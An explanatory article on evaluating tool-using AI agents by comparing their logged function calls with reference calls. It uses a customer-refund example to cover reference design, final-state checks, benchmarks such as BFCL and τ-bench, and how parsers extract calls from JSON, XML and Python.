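# Scoring tool-using AI agents by comparing their recorded function calls with reference calls

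## Tool calls, JSON agents and code agents

A tool-using AI agent is a large language model together with a program that lets it act through other software, for example to search a database, send an email or refund a customer. In *Evolutionary Perspectives on the Evaluation of LLM-Based AI Agents*, Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) distinguish agents from chatbots, which only reply to their users, by the ability to act on an environment and adapt to the results.

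One way to evaluate an agent is to record which functions it called, and with which values, and compare the record with calls that someone wrote down beforehand as correct. Judging whether a call is valid is difficult. Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025) give this difficulty as one of two reasons why the field had no standard test before *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, their benchmark, which compares calls by their syntax trees. Comparison is also harder because agents now make calls in two forms. Some write each call as structured data, while others write a program that makes the calls when it runs.

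### Tools and the agent loop

A language model produces text and cannot itself change a row in a database. A tool is a function outside the model that a developer has told the model about. In OpenAI's *Function calling*, the company's guide for developers, the definition of a function includes a name, a description of when and how to use it, and its parameters. The parameters follow JSON Schema, a notation for the fields and types that a piece of data may have. (JSON is a common text format for structured data.) An online shop might define a refund tool like this:

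```json
{
  "name": "refund",
  "description": "Refund an order, in full or in part.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "order_id": {"type": "string"},
      "amount":   {"type": "number"},
      "currency": {"type": "string", "default": "USD"}
    },
    "required": ["order_id", "amount"]
  }
}
```

The shop gives the model this definition but not the code that implements the function. The order number must be a string, and the amount must be a number. The currency is optional, and the shop's code assumes US dollars if it is missing.

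The agent loop starts when the application sends the model the user's request and the list of tools. The model replies with a tool call, and the application runs the matching function and sends back the result. This repeats until the model replies with its final text instead of more calls. According to *Code Mode*, a post by Varda and Pai on the blog of the infrastructure company Cloudflare, the model makes a call by emitting a special marker that corresponds to no ordinary text, then a JSON message, then a second marker that ends the call. The program running the model then pauses it, parses the message and passes it on as structured data. Nothing changes in the shop until the application executes the call.

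A tool call is a single invocation of a function offered to the agent. It consists of a function name and argument values. Providers also add an identifier that links each result to its call, but their formats otherwise differ slightly. OpenAI delivers the arguments as a JSON string, which the application has to decode, while Anthropic delivers them as an object in a field named `input`.

One response can hold several calls, so the number of calls in a run can differ from the number of responses. In *Programmatic tool calling (PTC)*, Navid (2025) shows a run in which Anthropic's model Claude had to find the engineers who had overspent their travel budgets. The first response held one call, for the list of team members. The second held eight, one for each engineer's expenses. The model's input then jumped from 2,473 tokens (fragments of text, often shorter than a word) to 51,744, because the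 model had to process every expense record before taking the next step.

### The refund task

Suppose the shop gives its support agent three tools:

- `list_orders(customer_id)`
- `get_order(order_id)`
- `refund(order_id, amount, currency="USD")`

Calls to the first two are read calls, which only fetch information. A call to `refund` is a write call because it changes something in the environment. Customer C7 reports that some of her orders arrived damaged and asks for her money back. Of her five orders, the damaged ones are A17, at 40 dollars, and A22, at 25.50 dollars. A correct run refunds only these two, in full.

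A JSON agent states each tool call as a structured object, which the surrounding program then executes. On this task it calls `list_orders`, sees in the result which orders are damaged and what they cost, and issues two refunds. That makes three calls. The first refund looks like this:

```json
{"name": "refund", "arguments": {"order_id": "A17", "amount": 40}}
```

A code agent writes a program in which the tools are ordinary functions. The same refund is then a line of Python:

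```python
refund("A17", 40)
```

The two forms carry the same function name and the same two values. The Python line leaves out the parameter names, which a reader has to recover from the order of the arguments. A code agent would seldom write that line for this task, though. It would more likely write something like the following:

```python
records = []
for order in list_orders("C7"):
    records.append(get_order(order["order_id"]))

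for record in records:
    if record["condition"] == "damaged":
        refund(record["order_id"], record["amount"])
```

This run makes eight calls: one to list the orders, five to look them up and two to refund. The five lookups were unnecessary because the list already included each order's condition and price, but the model wrote the program before any tool had returned anything. If the description of `list_orders` mentions only order numbers, fetching every record is the careful choice, and doing so inside a loop adds very little to the program. The program's text contains only three call expressions for the eight calls, and neither "A17" nor "40" appears in it.

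Execution also differs: a JSON agent's application reads the object and runs the function, while a code agent needs an interpreter to run its program, which then calls the tools. In the simplest arrangement, the program and the tools run on the same machine. In *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026), the agent loop runs the model's Python script as a separate process, and the script can import the tools as functions.

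In programmatic tool calling, Anthropic and OpenAI run the code their models write, while the developer's application runs the tools that the code calls. In Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling*, Claude writes Python that runs in an isolated container. Each time the code calls a tool function, it pauses and the application receives a request to run that tool. The application returns the result, the code resumes, and the model receives only the final output. OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling* follows the same pattern with JavaScript.

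These systems output each call in the same format as a JSON agent's calls, which is useful for scoring. A `caller` field records whether the call came directly from the model or from a program. The refund program above would therefore give the application eight structured calls with their actual values, such as "A17" and 40.

The same field lets developers open each tool to direct calls, calls from programs, or both, so a single run can mix the two. OpenAI recommends direct calls by default for writes, so that it stays clear who authorized an action. An agent that followed this advice would list and look up the orders inside a program and then request the two refunds directly as JSON objects. "JSON agent" and "code agent" are best read as names for how an agent makes its calls, and one model can switch between the two from one step to the next.

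### How code came into use beside JSON

Early language-model agents wrote their actions as text in a fixed format or as JSON. OpenAI added JSON function calling to its interface in June 2023. Its models could "output a JSON object containing arguments" for functions the developer had described (Kanaries, *OpenAI Function Calling*). Researchers had meanwhile used models to write code that steered robots and game characters, mostly with hand-made prompts and a fixed set of basic movements. *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) generalized this idea under the name CodeAct. Each CodeAct action is Python code, and the model receives the output or error message as its next observation. The paper argues that models have seen a great deal of code in training, and that a single loop can apply a tool to every input, whereas JSON needs a separate action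 for each. CodeAct also had the higher success rate on most of the 17 models tested.

Commercial versions followed in late 2025. Cloudflare's *Code Mode* (2025), which appeared on 26 September, converts an agent's tools into a programming interface in TypeScript, a typed form of JavaScript, and gives the model a single tool that runs code. Cloudflare acknowledges CodeAct as the inspiration and still labels the feature experimental. In early November, Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* made a similar case on grounds of cost. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way of connecting agents to outside tools.) Developers were connecting agents to hundreds or thousands of tools, and tool definitions and intermediate results were filling up the model's input. Anthropic's programmatic tool calling entered beta on 24 November 2025 and left it on 17 February 2026, according to the company's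 *Release notes*. OpenAI added a guide to its equivalent feature on 9 July 2026, according to the log in Tech Dev Notes' *OpenAI Docs* (2026), and OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* lists the feature as new in that model family.

Some agents still use JSON for tool calls. Patel and colleagues call it the dominant interface in deployed systems, although the only production system they cite as evidence is Chronos, a memory system. Anyone scoring agents today can expect to see both JSON and code.

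### Comparing a run with reference calls

The ordered record of the tool calls that an agent made in one run is its call log. The calls recorded in advance as correct for the task are the reference calls, which many papers call the ground truth. Patel and colleagues write this down compactly. A task consists of a user query *q*, a set of available functions *F* = {*f*₁, …, *f*ₖ}, and a reference *C*\* = {(*f*ᵢ, **a**ᵢ)}, where **a**ᵢ gives the argument values for call *i*. For the refund task, one candidate for *C*\* is the JSON agent's three calls:

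| Function | Arguments | Type of call |
|---|---|---|
| `list_orders` | customer_id = "C7" | read |
| `refund` | order_id = "A17", amount = 40 | write |
| `refund` | order_id = "A22", amount = 25.50 | write |

Patel and colleagues describe agreement with this reference in two ways. Their task definition requires the agent's set of calls to match *C*\*, but when they report accuracy, they count a task as correct if every required call is present with the right arguments. The customer got the right refund in both runs, and the JSON agent passes under either wording. The code agent made all three reference calls and five extra lookups, so it passes under the second wording but fails under the first if "match" is taken literally.

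Failing the code agent here would be a false negative, a correct run that the scorer fails. Loosening a criterion to remove false negatives can introduce false positives, which are incorrect runs that the scorer passes. For example, a scorer that checks only whether the three reference calls are present will pass the code agent, but it will also pass an agent that refunds A17, A22 and one of the undamaged orders.

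Grading the agent's final message is simpler, but the message doesn't reliably show which calls the agent made. In the refund task, the agent could write "I have refunded both damaged orders, 65.50 dollars in total" whether it issued the refunds, issued one of them twice, or issued none. A correct answer to a question about totals or counts doesn't reliably show this either. Patel and colleagues note that a code agent can answer some of these questions from information already stored in the model, without making every call, so they record separately whether the agent made all the required calls and whether it got the aggregate answer right.

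The call log also shows whether the agent failed by picking the wrong function, passing the wrong amount or stopping after the first refund, whereas a wrong final message shows only that something went wrong. A final-state check, which tests the environment after the run regardless of which calls the agent made, would also catch a missing refund. But it needs an environment that really changes, and call comparison can work without one. The tools in Patel and colleagues' test are echo stubs, stand-in functions that only return their arguments.

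The final message still matters. OpenAI warns that a program can return the right records while the message to the user leaves out a required field or caveat, and advises developers to test both. For example, if an agent refunds the two orders correctly but tells the customer that it could not help her, comparing function calls will not catch the error.

Scoring by call comparison proceeds in stages, and an error at any stage carries over into the later ones. First, someone writes the reference calls and decides, for instance, whether to include `list_orders`. The evaluator then captures the agent's calls with either a parser, which extracts them from the model's text or structured output, or a wrapper, which is code around each tool function that records a call before passing it on. Next, the scorer compares individual calls. The function names must match, and the scorer needs rules for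 whether 40 equals 40.0 and whether a missing currency equals "USD". The scorer then compares whole sequences, which requires rules for the five extra lookups and the order of the two refunds. Finally, people judge a sample of the same runs, and the evaluator counts how often the scorer failed a run they found correct or passed one they found incorrect.

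## Deciding what the reference should contain

Whoever writes the reference for the refund task must decide whether to include `list_orders`, whether to accept the two refunds in either order, and whether to list calls at all or only the result they should produce. These choices come before any agent runs, and they largely determine which correct runs the scorer will fail.

### The refund task in five forms

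The strictest form is one fixed sequence of calls:

```
1. list_orders(customer_id="C7")
2. refund(order_id="A17", amount=40)
3. refund(order_id="A22", amount=25.50)
```

The JSON agent's run matches this reference line by line. The code agent fails because of its five lookups. An agent that refunded A22 before A17 would also fail, although the customer wouldn't notice the difference.

A set of calls with accepted values drops the order and lists, for each argument, every value that counts as right:

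```
list_orders   customer_id: "C7"
refund        order_id: "A17"   amount: 40      currency: "USD" or omitted
refund        order_id: "A22"   amount: 25.50   currency: "USD" or omitted
```

Now the refunds can come in either order, and an agent that specifies the default currency also passes. The reference still needs a rule for calls outside the set. If the rule allows extra reads but no extra writes, the code agent passes, and an agent that refunds an undamaged order still fails.

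An author can also list several permitted routes:

```
Route 1: list_orders("C7") → refund("A17", 40) → refund("A22", 25.50)
Route 2: list_orders("C7") → get_order, once for each of the five orders
         → refund("A17", 40) → refund("A22", 25.50)
```

*AgentLens* (2026), a paper on scoring coding agents, builds a reference like this from two or more successful runs of the same task. It merges the steps that the runs share into a single graph, in which every path from start to finish is a known good solution. Equivalent actions count as the same step, such as searching for the same text with the programs `grep` and `rg`. In the refund task, the two routes would share their first step and then split. An agent that looked up only the two damaged orders would match neither path until someone added its route to the graph as a third path.

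A dependency graph records only which calls must come before which others:

```
list_orders("C7") ──> refund("A17", 40)
list_orders("C7") ──> refund("A22", 25.50)
```

No arrow connects the refunds, so either can come first. Meta's *ARE* (2025) describes a platform for testing agents in simulated environments, including a smartphone with email, chat and calendar apps. Its references are also graphs of this kind, but they contain only write calls, so the refund reference would contain only the two refunds. Matching a run against such a graph requires a dedicated algorithm.

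The last form contains no calls:

```
order A17:           refunded 40.00 USD
order A22:           refunded 25.50 USD
all other records:   unchanged
```

The third line catches an agent that also refunds an undamaged order. A convenient way to produce this expected state is to execute a correct set of calls and save the result. This still requires writing reference calls, but the scorer compares only the state they produce with the state the agent's calls produce.

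### Comparing calls or checking the final state

The Berkeley leaderboard of Patil and colleagues compares syntax trees for single requests but uses a state check for its multi-turn tests, in which a user makes several requests in a row involving simulated services such as a file system or a trading account. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) read this checker's source code for *CAREFUL-Bench*. The checker runs the agent's calls on one copy of the services and the reference calls on another. A turn passes if the two copies agree in all their public attributes and every result the reference calls returned is among the results the agent has obtained so far. The code also includes a check on call order, but it is switched off.

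The checker therefore doesn't penalize extra calls as long as the two copies still agree. It also ignores private attributes, including the file system's current directory, so an agent that moves into the wrong directory can pass unless a later call exposes the mistake.

The condition on results makes the score depend partly on which calls the agent makes. Suppose the customer names her two damaged orders, and the agent calls `get_order` on each instead of calling `list_orders`. It then issues the correct refunds, and the states match. If the reference contains `list_orders`, the turn still fails because the result of that call is missing from the agent's run. *Asking Earns Nothing* (Liu and Han, 2026) describes the same weakness, noting that an agent can fail an item because it reached the goal by a different sequence of calls or finished some of the work a turn earlier than the script expected.

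*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests customer-service agents in conversations with a customer played by a language model. The scorer compares the whole database at the end with a goal state and, if the customer also wanted information, searches the agent's messages for the required strings. In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items. If she can do only one, she prefers whichever saves her more money, and she wants to know both savings. The reference consists of one write call, which returns the bottle, and the strings "54.04" and "41.64". The agent may make any read calls along the way.

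The τ-bench software can also check individual actions, but according to *A Matter of TASTE* (2026), most tasks leave those checks out of the main score. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) similarly compares the final records in 507 business cases. In 30 of them, it also checks the agent's reply because the records alone cannot show whether the agent did what was required.

*ARE* gives the main argument for comparing write calls instead. Comparing a sequence of writes is equivalent to comparing the state after each write, so it distinguishes an agent that got everything right the first time from one that made a mistake and corrected it. The paper's example is an agent that adds a calendar event in the wrong place and then fixes it. Suppose the shop also had a tool that reverses refunds. An agent that refunded an undamaged order, noticed the mistake, reversed that refund and then refunded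 A17 and A22 would leave the same balances as a flawless agent, but its log would contain two more writes. *ARE* also notes that people find write calls easier to read and annotate than differences between states.

The Berkeley tests fall in between, because they check the state after each turn. An agent can repair a mistake within a turn and still pass, but as *Switchcraft* (2026) points out, it gets no credit for repairing the mistake in a later turn.

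Whether a corrected mistake should count depends on the task. A calendar event entered wrongly and corrected two seconds later harms nobody. *BizAgentBench* (Zhao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on payment work, where an unauthorized payment remains a violation even if the money is returned. In one example, an account holds 60 dollars and must never fall below 20, so paying a 60-dollar bill breaks the rule even if a refund follows. Four runs of the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash met their goals and ended with enough in reserve, but fell below the minimum along the way. Another model, Qwen3.8-27B, reached its goals in 42.0% of runs, but only 32.7% also kept to the rules throughout.

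Kovalenko and Redchych measured a similar gap on the Berkeley tests. They rescored the runs of 11 open models and counted destructive calls that the user had not requested, such as deletions and payments. The leading model lost 14.5 points, but the models' ranking hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.98). A state check may therefore be good enough for ranking models but overstate how often the best one behaves acceptably. The 14.5-point drop may be too large, because they counted any destructive call beyond the reference as unrequested, even if it belonged to a sensible alternative solution.

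How much a state check misses also depends on what the state contains. If the shop's database keeps a ledger of every refund and reversal, the corrected run and the flawless one end in different states, so the check can tell them apart. For this reason, Zhao and colleagues check ledgers, receipts and event histories.

### The assumption of one correct set of writes

Comparing writes works only if the task has a single correct set of them. *ARE* acknowledges that its scorer assumes this. If the reference sends a message with the Chats app and the agent uses the Messages app, the run fails, even if the user would have been happy with either.

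The refund tool allows partial refunds, so an agent could return the 40 dollars for A17 in two payments of 20. This run would fail a comparison with a reference that has one refund of 40, but it would pass a check of the order's balance. If the shop later added a tool that refunded several orders at once, a single call could replace both reference refunds. The reference covers only the solutions its author foresaw, and a more capable agent may well find others. *TIER* (2026), a paper on training agents to combine tools, likewise objects to rewarding similarity to a reference run, because this arbitrarily favors one valid path over reorderings and equivalent functions.

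One remedy is to write the task so that only one outcome is right. Yao and colleagues did this for τ-bench by revising the customer's instructions until no ambiguity remained. For example, the instructions have to specify a payment preference, because a customer without one might choose differently in each run and produce a different final database. A state check therefore also assumes a single correct final state, although it allows different sequences of calls to reach it.

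Specifying tasks this precisely can make them less realistic. Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) told annotators for *Gaia2*, the benchmark built on Meta's platform, to specify tasks precisely, but acknowledged that it was difficult to keep them realistic without giving away the solution. Real customers are often vague, so a test made up entirely of unambiguous requests leaves out part of a support agent's job.

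Another remedy is to replace the single answer with conditions. For Zhao and colleagues, a run succeeds if it satisfies *G* ∧ *P* ∧ *F*, where *G* covers the goals, *P* the rules that apply along the way, and *F* the things the agent must leave alone. For the refund task these could be:

- *G*: A17 and A22 show total refunds of 40 and 25.50 dollars.
- *P*: no order's refunds ever exceed its price.
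- *F*: no other order changes.

Two payments of 20 dollars now pass, as does any order of calls. However, conditions tend to pass violations that nobody foresaw, whereas reference calls tend to fail unexpected but good solutions.

*EnvFactory* (2026) combines calls and state in a formula for training agents:

*R* = *αR*_traj + (1 − *α*)*R*_state − *γP*_length

Here *R*_traj measures how well the agent's calls match the reference, *R*_state measures whether the final databases match, and *P*_length penalizes long runs. The weights *α* and *γ* set how much each part counts. The paper combines them on the grounds that neither a reference run nor the final state is enough to establish correctness by itself. Partial credit is useful in training, but a weighted sum is a poor way to judge whether a refund was handled correctly, because good scores elsewhere can offset a payment to the wrong order.

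Sometimes the agent should make no writes. Two of the four categories in the Berkeley multi-turn tests remove a needed function or value from one turn, and the agent is supposed to ask for it. The reference for that turn is blank, and Liu and Han found that the checker skips it, so an agent that guesses isn't caught. They compared 223 such items with the complete versions of the same requests. Of seven models, gpt-5.4 was the most accurate (80.7%) at acting when it had the information and holding back when it did not, but the official score ranked it sixth on those items. If the customer doesn't say which orders were damaged and the shop's records don't show it, the refund reference should state explicitly that the agent must not issue a refund.

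### Which reads to require

Many designs leave reads out of the reference. *ARE* does so because different ways of gathering information can lead to the same correct writes, and in Gaia2 agents can make any number of reads without penalty. For the refund task, this means no one has to decide whether `list_orders` or five `get_order` calls were the better way to find the damaged items.

Leaving out calls that only read data shortens references considerably. In the basic category of the Berkeley multi-turn tests, Kovalenko and Redchych counted 532 reads among 1,142 reference calls. Leaving out reads can also make references easier to reuse. Froger and colleagues added 320 scenarios to their original 800 by introducing random tool failures or replacing apps with other agents. They needed no new annotations because the changes the agent had to make stayed the same.

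The author must first know which calls only read state, and function names don't reliably show this. Kovalenko and Redchych executed all 128 functions in the Berkeley simulators, compared the state before and after each call, and found that 49 functions changed it. Liu and Han note that `echo`, which prints text, can also write it to a file, depending on its arguments. The author has to classify each call to such a function separately.

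Some reads matter in themselves. Suppose the shop adds a tool, `check_eligibility(order_id)`, and a policy that agents must use it before refunding anything. The reference now needs these dependencies:

```
check_eligibility("A17") ──> refund("A17", 40)
check_eligibility("A22") ──> refund("A22", 25.50)
```

Each refund needs its own check before payment, so checking order A17 doesn't cover order A22. Mohammadi (2026) built a simulated refund desk with such a policy in *trajectory-judge*. Its refund tool is designed to work even without the check, as a real payment system might. If an agent skips the check on an order that qualifies for a full refund, the customer still receives the right amount and the same message as if the agent had checked, so neither the final balance nor the agent's reply shows the violation.

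But a reference can easily require too much. The eight rules in Mohammadi's scorer missed all 50 planted errors in which the agent fetched the order a second time instead of reading the refund policy. An added rule requiring the full sequence of steps caught all 50 and raised no false alarms on correct scripted runs, but it also flagged 27 of the 47 real agent runs that the original rules had passed. Some of those agents may have skipped the policy, since the original rules didn't require reading it. Still, the scripted runs all followed the required order by design, so they could not reveal how many real agents would depart from it. It is safer to require only the reads that a policy names, each tied to the write it protects.

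The agent must also be able to find out about the requirement. *CoworkerBench* (2026), a benchmark of agents in a simulated organization, makes this one of its conditions for counting a failed check against an agent. It is unfair to fail the agent for ignoring the eligibility policy if the policy appears nowhere in the agent's instructions, documents or tool descriptions.

Some policies require the agent to talk to the user rather than read from the database. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can pass a τ-bench task after returning an item without the customer's explicit confirmation, which breaks the shop's rules. A list of database calls cannot represent this requirement. On Meta's platform, agents send messages to the user through a tool, so the platform can record those messages in the same log as other actions.

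### How people and programs produce references

Human annotators wrote the references for Gaia2. They explored a simulated phone, invented a task and drew the graph of write calls that would solve it. Other annotators validated each scenario over several rounds, and software flagged structural errors, such as an event unconnected to the rest of the graph. People understand what a request means and which policies matter, but they tend to write down the first solution that occurs to them. Independent reviewers reduce this bias, although those who see the proposed answer may not look for another.

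Yao and colleagues found it easier to copy an agent's actions and correct them than to write references from scratch, but an editor can overlook mistakes in a plausible run. Keeping the agent's choice of calls does less harm in τ-bench than it would elsewhere, because the scorer compares only the resulting database.

A solver program can produce references in bulk. Mohammadi's solver is a six-step script that verifies the customer, looks up the order, reads the policy, checks eligibility, refunds or escalates the case, and replies. A test confirms that the script follows the rules and reaches the right outcome on every generated task. References produced this way rarely contain errors where the rules are complete, but they all follow the same sequence of steps, and the method works only for tasks that a fixed program can solve.

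The third source is a language model's own successful run. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *MCPEval*, had one model write tasks and a stronger agent attempt them. If the agent succeeded, its run became the reference; if it failed, the task went back for rewriting. The references came from GPT-4.1, and the results favored models that worked as it did:

| Model | Strict match with reference calls | Task completion, as judged by a language model |
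|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.2% | 80.7% |
| o3 | 65.2% | 94.9% |

Liu, Qiu and colleagues conclude that the call scores reflect similarity to GPT-4.1's approach more than absolute quality. The completion scores aren't a neutral standard either, because they come from another language model, but skill alone can't easily explain a gap this large in opposite directions. The procedure also skews the choice of tasks, because a task is included only after the reference model has solved it.

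Drawing on several models reduces the influence of any one of them. Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, ran three models on each task and kept the tools that appeared in every successful run. They wanted to create impossible tasks by removing indispensable tools. People checked 283 of the resulting tasks and confirmed that over 94% were impossible, which means that in a few cases the removed tool had a substitute.

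On the two refund runs, this method keeps `list_orders` and `refund` and drops `get_order`, which only the code agent used. It gives the names of the required tools but not their arguments or order. *AgentLens* instead uses multiple runs to collect the routes an agent may take. Both methods depend on varied runs, because a habit shared by three models will look like a requirement.

### Testing a reference before use

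The first test is to replay the reference calls in a fresh environment and score the run, which should pass. If it doesn't, the reference may contain a wrong order number, the tools may behave differently from their descriptions, or two requirements may conflict. Zhao and colleagues replay their reference runs to confirm that an agent can meet all of a task's conditions together. But a replay can pass even if the reference doesn't do what the customer asked, for example if it refunds the wrong orders.

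A second person should solve the task from the same information the agent will receive, without seeing the reference. *Beyond Task Success* (2026), a benchmark of how efficiently agents use tools, collects three independent human solutions per task. If the second person refunds different orders from those in the reference, either the request is ambiguous or that person or the reference's author made a mistake. If they reach the same result with different calls, the reference may be too narrow. To help with this comparison, the reference's author can write out the intended solution in plain language, as *ARE* describes, so that a reviewer sees the reasoning behind the calls.

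The author then lists variations on the reference, decides what verdict each deserves, and runs them through the scorer. Zhao and colleagues test both valid alternatives and deliberate violations, as a scorer that accepts everything would pass the first kind of test. For the refund task with the eligibility policy, a short list might be:

| Variation | Verdict it should receive |
|---|---|
| Refund A22 before A17 | Pass |
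| Look up all five orders first | Pass |
| Give the currency as "USD" | Pass |
| Refund an undamaged order as well | Fail |
| Refund A17 twice | Fail |
| Check A22's eligibility only after refunding it | Fail |
| Refund A17 in two payments of 20 dollars | For the shop to decide |

The case in the last row is worth settling in advance. If the shop accepts split payments, the reference needs a second permitted set of writes or a check on the total. If the shop doesn't accept them, the tool description or policy given to the agent should include that rule.

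Invented variations catch only the problems their author expects, as *ARE* acknowledges about its own tests, so the final step is to run real agents. Yao and colleagues ran each τ-bench retail task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and examined every task with a success rate at or near zero. A task that no agent passes may be hard, or its reference may be wrong, and reading a few of the failed runs usually shows which. Liu and Han found 31 faulty items in the Berkeley multi-turn tests long after the leaderboard had come into wide use. New agents will also keep producing solutions that nobody listed. In *Beyond Task Success*, reviewers compare each one with the original task requirements and, if it is valid, can issue a new version of the scoring rules. Earlier runs then need rescoring to keep their scores comparable with later ones.

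## Reading calls from the model's output

To compare a run with its reference, the evaluator needs the agent's calls in the same form as the reference calls. For the first refund, the record should be:

```json
{"name": "refund", "arguments": {"order_id": "A17", "amount": 40}}
```

How a parser reads the model's calls depends on whether they appear in a structured field of the provider's response, as JSON or XML in ordinary text, or in source code.

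### Calls in a structured field

OpenAI's interface returns a list of output items. The refund of A17 is one of them:

```json
{
  "type": "function_call",
  "call_id": "call_2",
  "name": "refund",
  "arguments": "{\"order_id\": \"A17\", \"amount\": 40}"
}
```

The parser keeps every item of type `function_call` in the list. It copies each item's name and decodes the `arguments` string into an object, which gives the record above. In Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, the equivalent item has the type `tool_use` and needs no decoding.

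These fields are convenient because the program serving the model has already found the calls in the model's text. Commercial providers maintain this program for their own models, but evaluators who host a model themselves have to choose a parser that fits it, and the wrong parser can leave the fields empty.

### JSON or XML in text

The Berkeley leaderboard can read calls from the structured field or from plain text. In its prompt mode, as *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) explains, the tool descriptions go into the model's input as text, and a parser looks for calls in the reply. A reply in XML might look like this:

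```xml
I'll refund the first damaged order now.
<call name="refund">
  <param name="order_id">A17</param>
  <param name="amount">40</param>
</call>
```

The parser finds the `call` element, takes the function name from its attribute and collects the parameters. At this point the record still has a flaw:

```json
{"name": "refund", "arguments": {"order_id": "A17", "amount": "40"}}
```

The amount is a string because XML text has no number type. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) describes an on-device model whose format has the same limitation, since the model writes both strings and numbers as plain text and uses JSON only for lists and objects. The parser therefore has to look up each argument's type in the tool definition, which lists `amount` as a number and `order_id` as a string. It converts "40" to 40 but would keep an order number such as "1017" as a string.

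With JSON, the parser must find where the object begins and ends. The parser in *Beyond Fluent Generation* (2026), a benchmark of tool calls by small models, removes code block markers, takes everything from the first opening brace to the last closing brace, and decodes the result. This works for one call. But if the model writes both refunds as separate objects, the extracted text contains two objects, so decoding fails and both calls are lost. A safer parser scans from left to right and decodes each complete object in turn.

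Models also use different names for the fields. The parser in *AgentRobustBench* (2026) accepts six keys for the function name, including `name`, `function` and `action`, and five for the arguments. A tolerant parser recovers more calls, but it can also pick up a call that the agent only quoted, for example while explaining what it would do if an order were damaged. The agent can also get credit for output that the shop's software couldn't have executed. *Beyond Fluent Generation* handles this by reporting two rates, one for replies from which its parser recovered valid JSON and one for replies that were entirely valid JSON.

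### Python source as a syntax tree

A syntax tree represents the parts of a program, such as its calls, names and values, and how they fit together. Inspect Evals' *BFCL*, a version of the Berkeley tests for another evaluation framework, includes a question about a die that lands on six 60% of the time. The user wants to know the chance of exactly five sixes in 20 rolls, and the reference is a line of Python:

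```python
calc_binomial_probability(n=20, k=5, p=0.6)
```

Python's standard library can turn this line into a tree, shown here in simplified form:

```
Call
  function:  calc_binomial_probability
  keywords:  n = 20
             k = 5
             p = 0.6
```

The parser searches the tree for call nodes, keeps those whose names match an available tool, and copies the values:

```json
{"name": "calc_binomial_probability", "arguments": {"n": 20, "k": 5, "p": 0.6}}
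```

The arguments in `refund("A17", 40)` have no names, so the parser must also look up the names in the function's Python signature, where `order_id` comes before `amount`. The JSON definition is unreliable for this because the order of fields in a JSON object has no meaning.

None of this runs the code, so the parser can read a thousand programs without refunding anybody.

### What source code leaves out

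Suppose the description of `list_orders` now promises three fields for every order: `id`, `price` and `condition`. A code agent no longer needs the five lookups and can write:

```python
for o in list_orders("C7"):
    if o["condition"] == "damaged":
        refund(o["id"], o["price"])
```

The loop contains one written refund, but two refunds happen when it runs:

| Read from the source | Made when the program runs |
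|---|---|
| `list_orders("C7")` | `list_orders("C7")` |
| `refund(o["id"], o["price"])` | `refund("A17", 40)` |
| | `refund("A22", 25.50)` |

The calls made when the program runs match the three reference calls exactly, but a scorer that reads only the source code finds one refund too few and no argument values to compare. If the agent had written `!=` instead of `==`, the program would have refunded the three undamaged orders, and the parser would have extracted the same two calls. Scoring from the source code therefore cannot distinguish the correct program from a harmful one.

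A parser that looks for a function by name misses calls made through an alias. After `pay_back = refund`, the line `pay_back("A17", 40)` issues a refund, but the parser finds no call to `refund`. A better parser can follow a simple assignment like this, but it has more trouble with `map(refund, ids, amounts)`, which passes the function to other code that calls it, or with a program that assembles the function's name as a string. A parser can also mistake a different function for the tool if the agent defines its own helper called `refund`.

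Branches add calls that never happen:

```python
try:
    refund("A17", 40)
except TimeoutError:
    refund("A17", 40)
```

The last line is only a retry. If the first attempt succeeds, the customer gets one refund, but the source contains two refund calls, which looks like a double payment. Similarly, if a program crashes halfway through, the parser still extracts the calls that come after the crash in the code, even though they never ran.

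Arguments computed at run time are the most common obstacle. A parser can work out `80 / 2` and trace a variable that the program sets to 40. But in `refund("A17", get_order("A17")["amount"])`, the amount isn't known until the shop's database returns it. More sophisticated analysis can recover more calls but not all of them, because no general method can predict whether a given line will run.

An evaluator can read the calls from the source code when the program is just a list of calls with constant values, as in many single-request tests. If the program uses loops, branches or looked-up values, the evaluator has to record the calls as the program runs.

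### Errors that come from the parser

Even when the model's output contains the right call, the parser or scorer can mishandle it. The resulting entry in the scores usually looks like a mistake by the agent:

| Problem | Example | How it appears in the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Renamed function | `orders.refund` arrives as `orders_refund` | Wrong function |
| Several calls in one message | The parser keeps only the refund of A17 | Missing call |
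| Text around the JSON | "Here is the refund:" precedes the object | No call |
| Badly escaped newline | A program inside a JSON string contains a raw line break | No call |
| Number sent as a string | "40" instead of 40 | Wrong argument type |
| Unexpected key | `function_name` instead of `name` | Wrong or missing function |

Developers rename some functions because some interfaces don't allow dots in names. According to Anthropic's *Choosing a model*, a tool's name can contain only letters, digits, underscores and hyphens, so a developer must register `orders.refund` under another name. The scorer then has to restore the original name. EvalScope's *BFCL-v4*, the documentation for an evaluation library's version of the Berkeley tests, lists a setting for this, which is on by default. A table of original and registered names is safer than a rule that turns underscores into dots, since many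 original names contain underscores.

Calls can be missing because of a limit in the software around the model. Wang and Sang (2026), in *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring*, trained a model with software that executed at most one call per response. The software dropped 68 calls from the 40 responses that contained more than one. In the refund task, this limit would make an agent that issued both refunds in one response look as if it had stopped after the first.

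Newlines can cause errors when a program is passed inside a JSON string. JSON requires a line break within a string to be written as a backslash followed by the letter *n*. If the model writes a real line break, or forgets to escape a quotation mark, the JSON is invalid. If it escapes the line break twice, the JSON is valid, but the decoded program contains a stray backslash and fails with a syntax error. Scripts from three OpenAI models failed in much the same way in Patel and colleagues' tests.

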